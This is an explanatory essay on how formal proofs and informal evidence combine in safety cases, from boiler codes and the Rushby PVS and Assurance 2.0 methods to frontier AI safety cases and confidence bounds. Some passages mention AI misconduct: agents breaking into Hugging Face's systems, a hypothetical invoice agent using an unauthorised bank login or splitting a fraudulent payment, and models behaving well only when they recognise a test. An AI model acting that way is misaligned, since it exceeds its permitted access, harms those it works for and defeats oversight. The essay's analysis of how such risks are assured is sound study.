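# Formal proofs and informal evidence in AI safety arguments

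## What is an AI safety argument, and what can a proof say?

An AI safety argument gives reasons for believing that an AI system will not cause serious harm. The reasons are usually a mix of test results, expert opinion, records of past behaviour and, occasionally, a mathematical theorem. The most developed form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms decades before anyone proposed one for a language model.

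A formal proof derives a precisely stated theorem from stated assumptions by fixed rules of logic. If a computer program has verified every step, it is a machine-checked proof. A proof covers every case that its theorem describes, including cases nobody thought to test. But the theorem is about mathematical objects, while the conclusion people care about concerns a deployed system that interacts with users, networks and attackers. An argument that uses a theorem therefore still has informal parts, and the theorem may make rigorous only the part that was already easy.

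### From boiler codes to safety cases

Early safety rules were responses to accidents. Massachusetts passed a law regulating boilers in 1907 after several deadly explosions, and the engineering code behind it has since grown to more than 16,000 pages (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). Such rules work well against failures that have already happened but do little about new kinds, which become the main worry as designs grow more complex.

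Britain took a different approach. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case. Before the regulations took effect, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community began to require "safety reports". Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, the industry adopted them, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by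 more than 75%.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since it compares one industry before and after, with no comparison group. Buhl, Sett and colleagues want AI developers to adopt safety cases, but they concede in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They also cite critics who think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review.

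An explicit argument distinguishes a modern safety case from a file of reports, and safety cases came to include one because of computers. The British nuclear industry had written safety cases since the 1950s as narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor that relied on computers for more of its functions, including emergency shutdown. Engineers working on the safety case found no good way to fit software into the narrative, so they began to require an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. Even then, the argument was often buried in prose, and Rushby quotes reviewers who in 1995 still had to annotate industrial safety cases to extract it. Frustration with this led to diagram notations such as Goal Structuring Notation.

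### What a safety case contains

A safety case is an argument for a conclusion, called the top claim. In the case that Buhl and colleagues sketch for a current AI model, the top claim is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk in its deployment. Risk is "unacceptable" if the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. The system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Narrower sub-claims support the top claim, such as the claim that the model lacks a particular dangerous capability. Evidence supports the lowest sub-claims. In the sketch, it includes evaluation reports, consultations with experts and the findings of outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave. The case also specifies who can use the system, with which safeguards, and up to what point. The developer has to write a new case once the model's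 abilities have improved past a stated margin.

A safety case has to explain why its evidence is enough, so a list of passed tests is not a safety case by itself. A company's safety framework, its general plan for managing risk across all its frontier (most capable) models, is not one either. Even if a developer shows that a model stays below every danger threshold in the framework, it still needs to argue that models below those thresholds are safe enough.

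The last component is the defeater, a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, "The model may have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason" is a defeater for a sub-claim that rests on behavioural tests. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows doubts to remain, but only if the writers have found them and are confident that none could change the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that a frontier safety case published by Phuong and colleagues in 2025 was not sound, partly because they and later reviewers had identified defeaters that remained unresolved.

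### Who asks for one

Regulators in some older industries ask for safety cases. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires one from makers of infusion pumps. For AI, much of the push has come from researchers and developers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find safety cases in the safety policies of leading developers and in two international documents, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report. The wording varies a good deal. In its 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case", effectively a safety case, that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

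OpenAI has been the most explicit. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

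*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. A person from outside the training team writes a dissent that looks for defeaters, or holes in the safety case, and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

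The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the list a good one to aspire to but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried, among other things, that it relies on enumerating risks, a difficulty familiar to safety engineers and discussed below.

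By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and stated that a model needs a safety review before moving to each next stage. Outside assessors now complement those cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one assessor, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four claims rest on observation and judgement.

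Government requirements are less settled. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its processes for assessing and mitigating catastrophic and "systemic" risks fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play.

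### What a proof establishes

Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, pays a firm's invoices. A short program sits between the agent and the bank, and engineers have a machine-checked proof that this program never releases a payment above $10,000. The firm's top claim is that wrong payments cost it at most $100,000 a month.

The theorem is valuable because it holds whatever the agent requests, including anything a confused or hostile agent might try. No series of tests on the agent could guarantee that. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the limits of testing with airliners, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take about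 a billion hours, or some 115,000 years.

The engineers have proved only that the program meets its specification, the precise statement of the property that the proof should establish. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who says that nobody can prove more than this, even in theory, and that mathematics cannot settle whether the specification does anything useful. Graydon argues in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that source code is itself a formal description, so a proof about code relates one formal description to another and does not prove a claim about a system in the real world. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby keep the verification outside the safety case and use its result as evidence for a modest claim, of the form "this source code satisfies this specification". Other claims address whether the specification is the right one and whether to trust the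 proof tool.

The firm still has to connect the theorem about the program to the money it could lose. If the cost of a wrong payment is the amount paid, and no wrong payment exceeds $10,000, then *w* wrong payments in a month cost at most *w* × $10,000. If *w* is at most ten, they cost at most $100,000. This reasoning is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Here soundness depends on two premises that the theorem does not prove: every payment passes through the program, and at most ten payments a month are wrong. If the agent finds a login to the bank's website and sends $250,000 to a fraudster, the proof is still correct but the top claim is false. The same is true in a month with eleven wrong payments of $10,000 each.

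Validity in this strict sense belongs to deductive arguments, in which the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion. In an inductive argument true premises make the conclusion likely, and new evidence can still overturn it. Graydon's example is a pattern found in most safety arguments: the engineers searched adequately for hazards, they have dealt acceptably with every hazard they found, so they have dealt acceptably with all hazards. One accident from a hazard they missed refutes it. A writer can make the argument deductive by changing the opening premise to "the engineers found all the hazards", but as Graydon observes, this only moves the uncertainty into the premise. (Mowshowitz's worry about lists of risks is this problem again.)

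Bloomfield and Rushby would make the change anyway. They argue that a step that merely suggests its conclusion may hide a missing sub-claim, whereas an explicit premise such as "we have identified all hazards" gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge. Both positions seem right, and they are compatible. Rewriting an inductive argument as a deductive one shows where the doubt is but does not reduce it. The invoice argument is already deductive, and most of the doubt is about the words "at most ten".

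### Three senses of "formal"

Graydon distinguishes three things people can mean when they call a safety argument formal. The first is that the argument has a fixed syntax, with rules about which kinds of element may connect to which. Goal Structuring Notation has such rules, though the text inside its boxes is ordinary English. The second is that the argument uses symbols in place of words, so that "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground" becomes a short logical formula. The third is that the argument is deductive.

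An argument can have one of these properties without the others. "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" is deductive but uses no symbols or diagram. The invoice argument is also deductive, and a bookkeeper could follow it. Conversely, a safety case can fill a strict diagram with logical formulas and still rest on an inductive leap about hazards. Researchers have proposed formalising whole safety arguments in each of these senses, but Graydon surveyed twenty such papers and found no substantial evidence of benefit. So a reader who sees a safety case described as "formal" learns little about how well the evidence supports its top claim.

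### Facts, specification, requirement

The British software engineer Michael Jackson, partly in work with Pamela Zave in the 1990s, gave a compact scheme for the gap between a program and its purpose. Facts about the surroundings, together with a specification, should entail the requirement:

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The requirement *R* is what people want to be true in the world. The specification *S* describes what the program does in terms of the inputs it can read and the outputs it can send. The facts *K* are whatever holds in the surroundings regardless of the program. *R* usually concerns things beyond these inputs and outputs, so the program cannot bring it about directly. For example, the software that controls an aircraft's thrust reversers cannot detect the ground directly. It reads sensors, and someone has to know how the sensor readings relate to the aircraft being on the ground.

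If a proof relies on *K*, then *K* must be stated mathematically, and this mathematical description of the surroundings is called the world model. The informal claim that the real situation matches the mathematics is a bridge premise. In the invoice example, *R* is the $100,000 limit, *S* is the $10,000 cap on each release, and everything else belongs to *K*.

| Premise | Part of the scheme | Support | What would make it false |
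|---|---|---|---|
| The program never releases a payment above $10,000 | *S* | Proved | A fault in the proof tool, the compiler or the hardware |
| Every payment passes through the program | *K* | Tested: staff try other routes to the bank and check who holds its passwords | A route nobody tried, such as a company card saved on a supplier's website |
| At most ten payments a month are wrong | *K* | Judged, with help from trial runs on old invoices | A wave of forged invoices unlike the old ones |
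| "Payment" and "amount" mean the same to the program as to the bank | *K*, as a bridge premise | Judged, after engineers compare the two systems | An invoice for £9,000, which the program reads as 9,000 and passes |

The proof matters because, without the cap, a single wrong payment could empty the account. A limit of ten wrong payments would then not limit the loss. With the cap, the firm only has to limit the number of wrong payments and keep the other payment routes closed. But the agent can still split a fraudulent $40,000 into four payments of $10,000, and the program will release each one as specified. The only limit on this kind of loss is the premise that at most ten payments will be wrong, which rests on judgment.

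The firm could go further and write the facts in *K* as logical formulas, so that a computer also checks the step to *R*, including the multiplication. The computer would then have verified every inference from the premises to the top claim. But the firm would know no more than before about whether the agent can reach the bank some other way, or how many forged invoices will arrive next month.

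## How are proofs and judgements joined in one argument?

Engineers have three main ways of combining a proof with evidence and judgement. They can cite the proof as one item of evidence in an argument written in ordinary language. They can use software to turn proofs into pieces of argument, and join these to pieces written by hand. Or they can write the whole argument in logic, with the human judgements as assumptions, so that a computer checks every inference. In all three, people still have to decide whether the mathematics describes the real system.

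### A proof as one item of evidence

In 2008 the safety researcher Michael Holloway published a small example of the simplest arrangement. Its six short paragraphs, which Rushby (2013) reprints in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, give an argument that a control system is acceptably safe. The engineers have identified three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. They eliminated H1, with formal verification (a proof that a design or program has a stated property) as the evidence. H2 could be catastrophic, and a fault tree analysis puts its probability below one in a million per year. A fault tree works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. H3 is less severe, and a similar analysis puts its probability below one in a thousand per year. These figures match the limits for hazards of each severity. The developers also built the primary protection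 system to integrity level 4 and the secondary one to level 2, where a higher level demands a more rigorous development process.

This argument covers the proof in one sentence. Holloway was comparing notations, so he had no reason to elaborate, but a reviewer would want to know which property the engineers proved and why it removes H1. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai ask that any claim that software is correct come with the software's specification, an assumption that the specification is valid, and a justification of why correctness matters to the system's safety. For the invoice program, these would be the $10,000 cap, the assumption that the program and the bank mean the same thing by "amount", and an explanation of how capping each payment helps to limit the monthly loss.

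### Argument fragments generated from proofs

Denney, Pai and Pohl (2012), in *Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, describe software that generates pieces of argument from proofs and joins them to hand-written pieces. Their longer NASA report, *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2011), uses the Swift, an unmanned aircraft developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, as its example.

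The hand-written part starts from the claim that the Swift is safe at a given site, in certain weather, for a specified mission and configuration. It narrows to failures during descent, then to the flight software, then to the autopilot, and finally to two calculations, which set the ailerons and the elevators (the hinged surfaces that roll and pitch the aircraft). From there, a tool called AutoCert breaks the claim that a calculation is correct into verification conditions, formulas that together imply the claim, and passes them to automated theorem provers. Five provers together proved all 64 conditions, 51 for the ailerons and 13 for the elevators. Other software turned the results into a diagram that cites the relevant line of source code and the prover used for each proof.

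The generated fragments also record what the proofs assume. AutoCert does not check the code inside library functions, so the diagram has to show how someone checked them, for instance by inspection. For the aileron calculation alone, the generated text lists twenty assumptions about the program's data, such as that a particular variable holds the aircraft's current heading, and few people would write them all down by hand.

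Still, the proofs establish less than "the aileron calculation is correct" suggests. They need to show only that the output variable holds a quantity of the kind "desired aileron setting". The provers do this by tracking kinds of quantity through the code. Subtracting a desired roll from a current roll gives a roll error, and the controller function turns a roll error into a desired aileron setting. The engineers gave AutoCert this last rule, which belongs to a set of geometry and navigation rules that, as Denney and colleagues say, "has not yet been validated". A controller tuned so badly that it rolled the aircraft over would also pass under these rules. The hand-written part was provisional too, because the researchers filled in the likelihood and severity of the hazards themselves and warned that the values did not reflect the Swift's actual risks. The 64 proofs therefore connect a placeholder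 hazard table to unvalidated rules. That is fair for a demonstration of a method, but the number of proofs does not measure how safe the aircraft is.

Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, keep the proofs and the argument in a single document. Their tool, Isabelle/SACM, combines Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, with a standard format for assurance cases (safety cases and similar arguments about properties such as security). Claims are written in English but can link to definitions and theorems. If a claim refers to a theorem that does not exist, Isabelle reports an error, and if someone edits the model, Isabelle rechecks whatever depends on it. They deliberately kept the argument outside Isabelle's logic so that it could include informal reasoning.

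They tried the tool on Tokeneer, a system that guards the door to a secure area by checking a smart card and, usually, a fingerprint. One security requirement says when Tokeneer may unlock the door. The argument that Tokeneer meets it rests on three claims:

1. The formal model of Tokeneer is valid.
2. The formal requirement correctly expresses the English one.
3. The model satisfies the formal requirement.

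Isabelle checked a proof of the third claim. The other two appear in the diagram without supporting argument. Nemouchi and colleagues accept that such claims usually need informal support, and they cite a 2014 paper by Habli and Kelly for the point that people must validate formal models informally.

In the second claim, the English requirement allows the door to open for a user with the right credentials or, failing that, for a guard with an administrator's card. The theorem covers only users, because the researchers chose to formalise only that part. But the top claim in their diagram is that Tokeneer satisfies the requirement, with no qualification. Although the proof is correct and the links all work, a reader would have to compare the English with the formula to notice that the guard is missing.

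### The whole argument in logic

The most ambitious approach is to formalise the argument as well as the proofs beneath it. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, did this for Holloway's example, using the theorem prover PVS. He doubted that people can reliably check an argument as large as a real safety case, and asked whether a reviewer would notice if a small change made a sound case unsound. Some evidence supports his doubt. William Greenwell and colleagues examined three industrial safety cases in 2006 and found logical fallacies in all of them, and the two reviewers of each case differed considerably in the flaws they found.

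Write *c* for the claim, *s* for the system and *x* for its context. Rushby's main rule is then:

appropriate(*c*, *s*, *x*) ∧ [∀*h* ∈ allhazards(*c*, *s*, *x*): handles(*s*, *h*)] ⇒ safe(*c*, *s*, *x*)

In words, if the claim is appropriate for this system and context, and the system handles every hazard, then the system is safe. "Appropriate", "handles" and "safe" are uninterpreted predicates, so they have no meaning in PVS beyond what the axioms (the starting assumptions) state. If someone replaced "safe" with "purple" throughout, the proof would still work. Engineers therefore don't have to define safety mathematically, but readers have to judge whether the axioms are true of safety in the ordinary sense.

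The set of hazards gets similar treatment. Rushby considered starting from a set of all potential hazards and adding a test that picks out the real ones. Logically this is almost the same, but it implies that a complete list of potential hazards exists somewhere, and he thought that was false. He used an uninterpreted function, allhazards, whose value comes from human judgement:

good_doc(hazard_doc) ⇒ allhazards(*c*, *s*, *x*) = {H1, H2, H3}

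Here hazard_doc stands for the hazard analysis report. If reviewers find the report adequate, they add good_doc(hazard_doc) as an axiom, and PVS derives that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. Variants of good_doc can record the developers' approval separately from the reviewers'.

The argument about H2 shows how these approvals combine:

1. From the approved hazard report, PVS derives that H2 is catastrophic.
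2. Two further axioms say that a catastrophic hazard may occur with a probability of at most one in a million per year, and that the software must reach a certain integrity level.
3. From an approved fault tree report, PVS derives that H2 stays within the limit, and from another approved report, that the software reaches the level.
4. A general rule says that a system meeting both conditions has mitigated the hazard, and another says that a mitigated hazard counts as handled.

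PVS derives that the system handles H2. Once it has done the same for H1 and H3, the main rule yields "safe". The check takes seconds, and PVS can list every axiom it used.

PVS checks that the chain has no gaps. If the reviewers do not approve the fault tree report for H2, PVS can no longer derive that the system is safe. It does not check whether a report deserved approval, whether an approved report supports the statement its axiom attaches to it, or whether handling each hazard is enough to make a system safe. Even the formal verification of H1 enters the argument as a report with an approval attached, which PVS treats exactly as it treats a report of expert opinion. Rushby notes that engineers could instead verify the elimination of H1 on a detailed model of the design. They would still need a reason to believe the model.

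In 2013 Rushby formalised the example again and this time found that he could not connect its last paragraph, on integrity levels, to the rest of the argument. Presumably the fault trees assumed that the protection software rarely fails, and the integrity levels were meant to justify this assumption, but Holloway did not say so. Rushby added a rule to connect them, and PVS then proved the system safe.

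He then imagined reviewers who object that H2 and H3 might occur together. To let them test their doubts, he rewrote each premise *p* as ¬*d* ⇒ *p*, where *d* stands for "there is a defeater for *p*". PVS can use *p* while *d* is false, but not once a reviewer sets *d* to true.

| Change to the argument | Can PVS prove "safe"? |
|---|---|
| The argument covers H1, H2 and H3 separately | Yes |
| Developers add the joint hazard H23 and assume that a system that handles H2 and H3 also handles H23 | Yes |
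| Reviewers doubt this assumption and switch it off | No |
| Developers add that a similar earlier system handled a similar hazard | Yes |
| Reviewers doubt that the two systems are similar enough and switch this off too | No |
| Reviewers accept that at least one of the two arguments about H23 holds | Yes |

The answer changes four times, although the control system stays the same. In the final version, two argument legs (separate lines of argument for the same claim) support the conclusion that the system handles H23. The reviewers doubted each leg but accept that the two cannot both fail. This judgement enters the formal argument as a single axiom, but it is a substantial one, because the same oversight could undermine both legs. PVS can show exactly how the conclusion depends on the axiom. Whether the reviewers should accept it is partly a question of probability, which PVS does not address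 here.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, turned these ideas into a method that does not require a theorem prover. Writers keep the argument in ordinary language but hold it to the standards of a deductive proof. If the sub-claims do not guarantee their parent claim, the writer adds a side-claim that closes the gap. For example, a writer might support the claim that a testing process was sound with the sub-claims that the engineers had a sound way of judging the results, followed a sound procedure, and tested the actual software. Something else could still have gone wrong, so the writer adds the side-claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests, and must support it with evidence. In early drafts, the writer can instead add a side-claim that something is missing and leave it unsupported as a reminder.

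The bottom of the argument, where evidence meets claims, is a matter of judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to ask whether the evidence distinguishes a claim from its negation. One measure they discuss, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)]

P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | ¬*c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is zero when the two are equal. They mostly advise against filling in numbers, since rough answers such as "low" and "high" are enough to expose weak evidence. Comparing the two probabilities is useful for proofs too. A machine-checked proof is strong evidence that the invoice program never releases more than $10,000, because it would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. The proof has zero weight as evidence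 that $10,000 is the right cap, because the engineers could have proved the same theorem about a badly chosen cap.

Writers also have to look for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. The search ends when the case meets their indefeasibility criterion, which requires that the writers have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

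This criterion is demanding, and it has the same weakness as a list of hazards. The writers can show that they answered the doubts they found, but their only evidence that no other credible doubt exists is that they searched hard.

### Does formalising only move the uncertainty?

Holloway writes that the engineers dealt with "all identified hazards", while Rushby's axiom is that H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards. The formal claim is stronger but rests on the same evidence, a hazard analysis report. Deciding whether to approve hazard_doc is no easier than judging the original argument, so on this point formalizing the argument has moved the uncertainty without reducing it.

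Bloomfield and Rushby argue, however, that doubts have "nowhere to hide" when the steps are deductive. Holloway's example partly supports them. Formalising it did more than move the uncertainty, because it exposed a gap in the reasoning, the disconnected paragraph on integrity levels, and showed what would fill it. Rushby could find this gap without knowing anything more about the control system. He calls uncertainty about whether the conclusion follows "logic doubt", and argues that a theorem prover can eliminate it.

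PVS proved the system safe even though H23, the joint hazard, was missing from the axiom that lists the hazards. The reviewers in the story raise it because two protection systems can fail at the same moment, a standard concern among safety engineers. The axiom gave them a specific line to amend, but the line contained no clue to what was missing. Rushby calls uncertainty about whether our knowledge of the system is accurate and complete "epistemic doubt", and leaves it to human reviewers. Formalising makes this uncertainty visible as an assumption, but that only helps if someone who knows the subject examines it. Graydon warns that formalisation might limit the audience to people who can read formal logic. That could exclude an operator who has seen both protection systems fail.

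All this evidence comes from a toy example with imaginary reviewers. Rushby concluded in 2010 that the most important next task was to test experimentally whether formalisation helps.

### Formal evidence in frameworks for AI

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) departs from the deductive standard. It describes safety arguments as mostly inductive and traces them to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work in the 1950s explained how evidence can support a claim without proving it. Rushby thought Toulmin's approach suited ethics or aesthetics, where reasonable people can disagree, but that reasonable people should agree on the conclusion of a sound safety argument. Such agreement is harder to expect for AI models, since experts often disagree about what a test result shows.

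In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a proof as one item of evidence, as in Holloway's prose. Formal methods are one of seven families of evidence in their framework, alongside empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven and model-based evidence and data from operation. They explain that AI pushes safety arguments away from deduction because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, whereas engineers traditionally designed a system to a precise specification and could then check it against that specification. Often there is no settled right answer to test against, so developers argue in the safety case that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces.

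They also point out that a company may build on a model that another company controls and can change without notice. A proof about the company's own software would still hold after such a change, but an approved test report would describe a model that is no longer in use. In Rushby's scheme the approval would remain an axiom, and PVS would still prove the system safe until someone removed that axiom.

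## How much confidence does one proven sub-claim add?

In Rushby's formal version of Holloway's example, PVS treats an approved report as true, but reviewers are rarely that sure. They may be almost certain of one premise and quite doubtful about another, and a proof that the conclusion follows does not settle how confident they should be in it. Probability theory partly answers this by setting a lower bound on their confidence.

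### Adding up the doubts

In a deductive argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is no greater than the probability that some premise is false, and that is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. Call one minus a person's confidence in a claim their doubt about it. If premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ entail a conclusion *c*, then:

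doubt(*c*) ≤ doubt(*p*₁) + doubt(*p*₂) + … + doubt(*p*ₙ)

This is a theorem of the probability logic developed by the philosopher Ernest Adams, and it holds whether or not the premises are independent. Rushby (2016) calls it "Adams' Uncertainty Accumulation" in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*.

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent has confidence 0.95 that the program never releases more than $10,000 per payment, 0.90 that every payment passes through the program, and 0.80 that at most ten payments a month are wrong. The doubts are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which sum to 0.35, so the firm can be at least 0.65 confident that wrong payments cost at most $100,000 a month. Engineers then produce a machine-checked proof of the first premise, which raises confidence in it to 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for faults in the tools and hardware. If the firm instead spent that effort on the third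 premise, for instance by having clerks check invoices from new suppliers, it could raise its confidence in that premise to 0.95.

| | Program | Routing | Count | Floor for the top claim | Highest probability that all three premises hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Program proved | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.699 | 0.80 |
| Count improved | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
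| Both | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.849 | 0.90 |

The proof raises the floor by 0.049 and the clerks raise it by 0.15. The probability that all three premises are true can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, so proving the program leaves the upper bound in the last column at 0.80. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is the product of the confidences, which is 0.684 at the start, 0.719 with the proof and 0.812 with the clerks.

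A proof cannot add more confidence than the doubt it removes, and the firm already had little doubt about the program. If nobody had tested the program and the firm's confidence in it were only 0.5, the floor would start at 0.20 and the same proof would raise it to 0.699. So whether a proof merely makes the easy part rigorous depends on how doubtful that part was before.

The table leaves out the firm's fourth premise, that "payment" and "amount" mean the same to the program as to the bank. Including it at a confidence of 0.95 would lower every floor by 0.05, slightly more than the proof adds. The loss grows with the number of premises. The text that AutoCert generated for the Swift's ailerons listed twenty assumptions. At a confidence of 0.95 in each, the floor would be zero, and at 0.99 it would be 0.80.

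AI safety cases have the same problem with far fewer premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) examines a fragment of a case about misuse of a model for cyberattacks. The fragment claims that the developer will take a dangerous function out of service within a week. Three sub-claims support this, each with an estimated confidence: monitoring detects every novel attack within a day (48%), the developer revises the safety case within five days of detection (81%), and the system goes offline within a day of the top claim becoming false (56%). The sum-of-doubts floor is zero, and the product is about 22%. Proving that the shutdown works on time would raise the product only to 39%, because the main doubt is about detection. Barrett and colleagues suspect that high confidence in the lowest-level claims will be very hard to reach, especially for claims about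 uncertain future events.

### When the argument is flawed

The floor is calculated as if any false premise made the conclusion false, but often the conclusion is still true. For example, eleven wrong payments of $50 would make the firm's third premise false but cost only $550. To estimate a risk, one also needs to know how much harm is likely if the argument fails.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for this. A report says that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound:

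P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

Even when a proof is correct, a flaw in the argument connecting it to the real system can account for most of the risk. Suppose engineers prove that a system's risk of failure is one in a million, but the connecting argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of failure is one in ten if it is flawed. The proved risk contributes about 0.000001 to the total, and the possible flaw contributes 0.0001. The total risk is therefore about one in 10,000, a hundred times the proved figure. A stronger theorem that reduced the proved risk to one in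 a billion would still leave the total at about one in 10,000.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database were retracted, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat retractions as a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

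They also split the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory is adequate (*T*), the model derived from it is adequate (*M*), and the calculations are correct (*C*). Assuming that the calculations are independent of the rest:

P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*C*)

A machine-checked proof mostly improves P(*C*), which is useful because people make many mistakes. Hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, and one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results. But the proof doesn't change the other two factors. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues count this as a calculation error, but proofs that each program met its own specification could have missed it, just as the proof about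 the invoice program misses the £9,000 invoice.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, unknown flaws could just as easily make the true risk lower than the estimate as higher, but if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They argue that although any argument might be flawed, a second, independent one can help justify such a low figure, because it is less likely that both are flawed than that one is.

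For the invoice firm, the formula suggests that having the bank also stop payments at a daily total would be a cheaper option than the proof or the clerks. With that limit, the firm might judge that a month in which some premise failed would have only a one in ten chance of still costing over $100,000. The risk would then be at most 0.035 without the proof and 0.030 with it, compared with bounds of 0.35 and 0.301 without the limit.

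### A second argument leg

Safety engineers have long used a second argument to increase confidence in a claim. Some standards call for one argument based on testing and another based on proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to not putting all your eggs in one basket. Doubts within a single argument add, but if either argument alone would be enough and the two fail independently, the doubts about them multiply. Two such arguments with doubts of 0.05 and 0.10 would leave a doubt of 0.005.

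Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how much of this gain remains when the legs depend on related assumptions. Their example is a safety system that acts on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system. The claim is that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run 4,602 tests and see no failures. In the verification leg, they show that the system meets its specification. The verification leg assumes that the specification is right, and the testing leg assumes the same of the oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether an output was correct. The same misunderstanding can make both the specification and the oracle wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification and always passes tests judged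 by a wrong oracle.

One of their calculations isolates the effect of this overlap. An expert thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the specification is wrong, and trusts verification completely if the specification is right. After both legs succeed, the remaining doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 0.098 if the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong. The doubt is more than four hundred times larger in the second case, although the tests, the verification and the probability of a wrong specification are the same.

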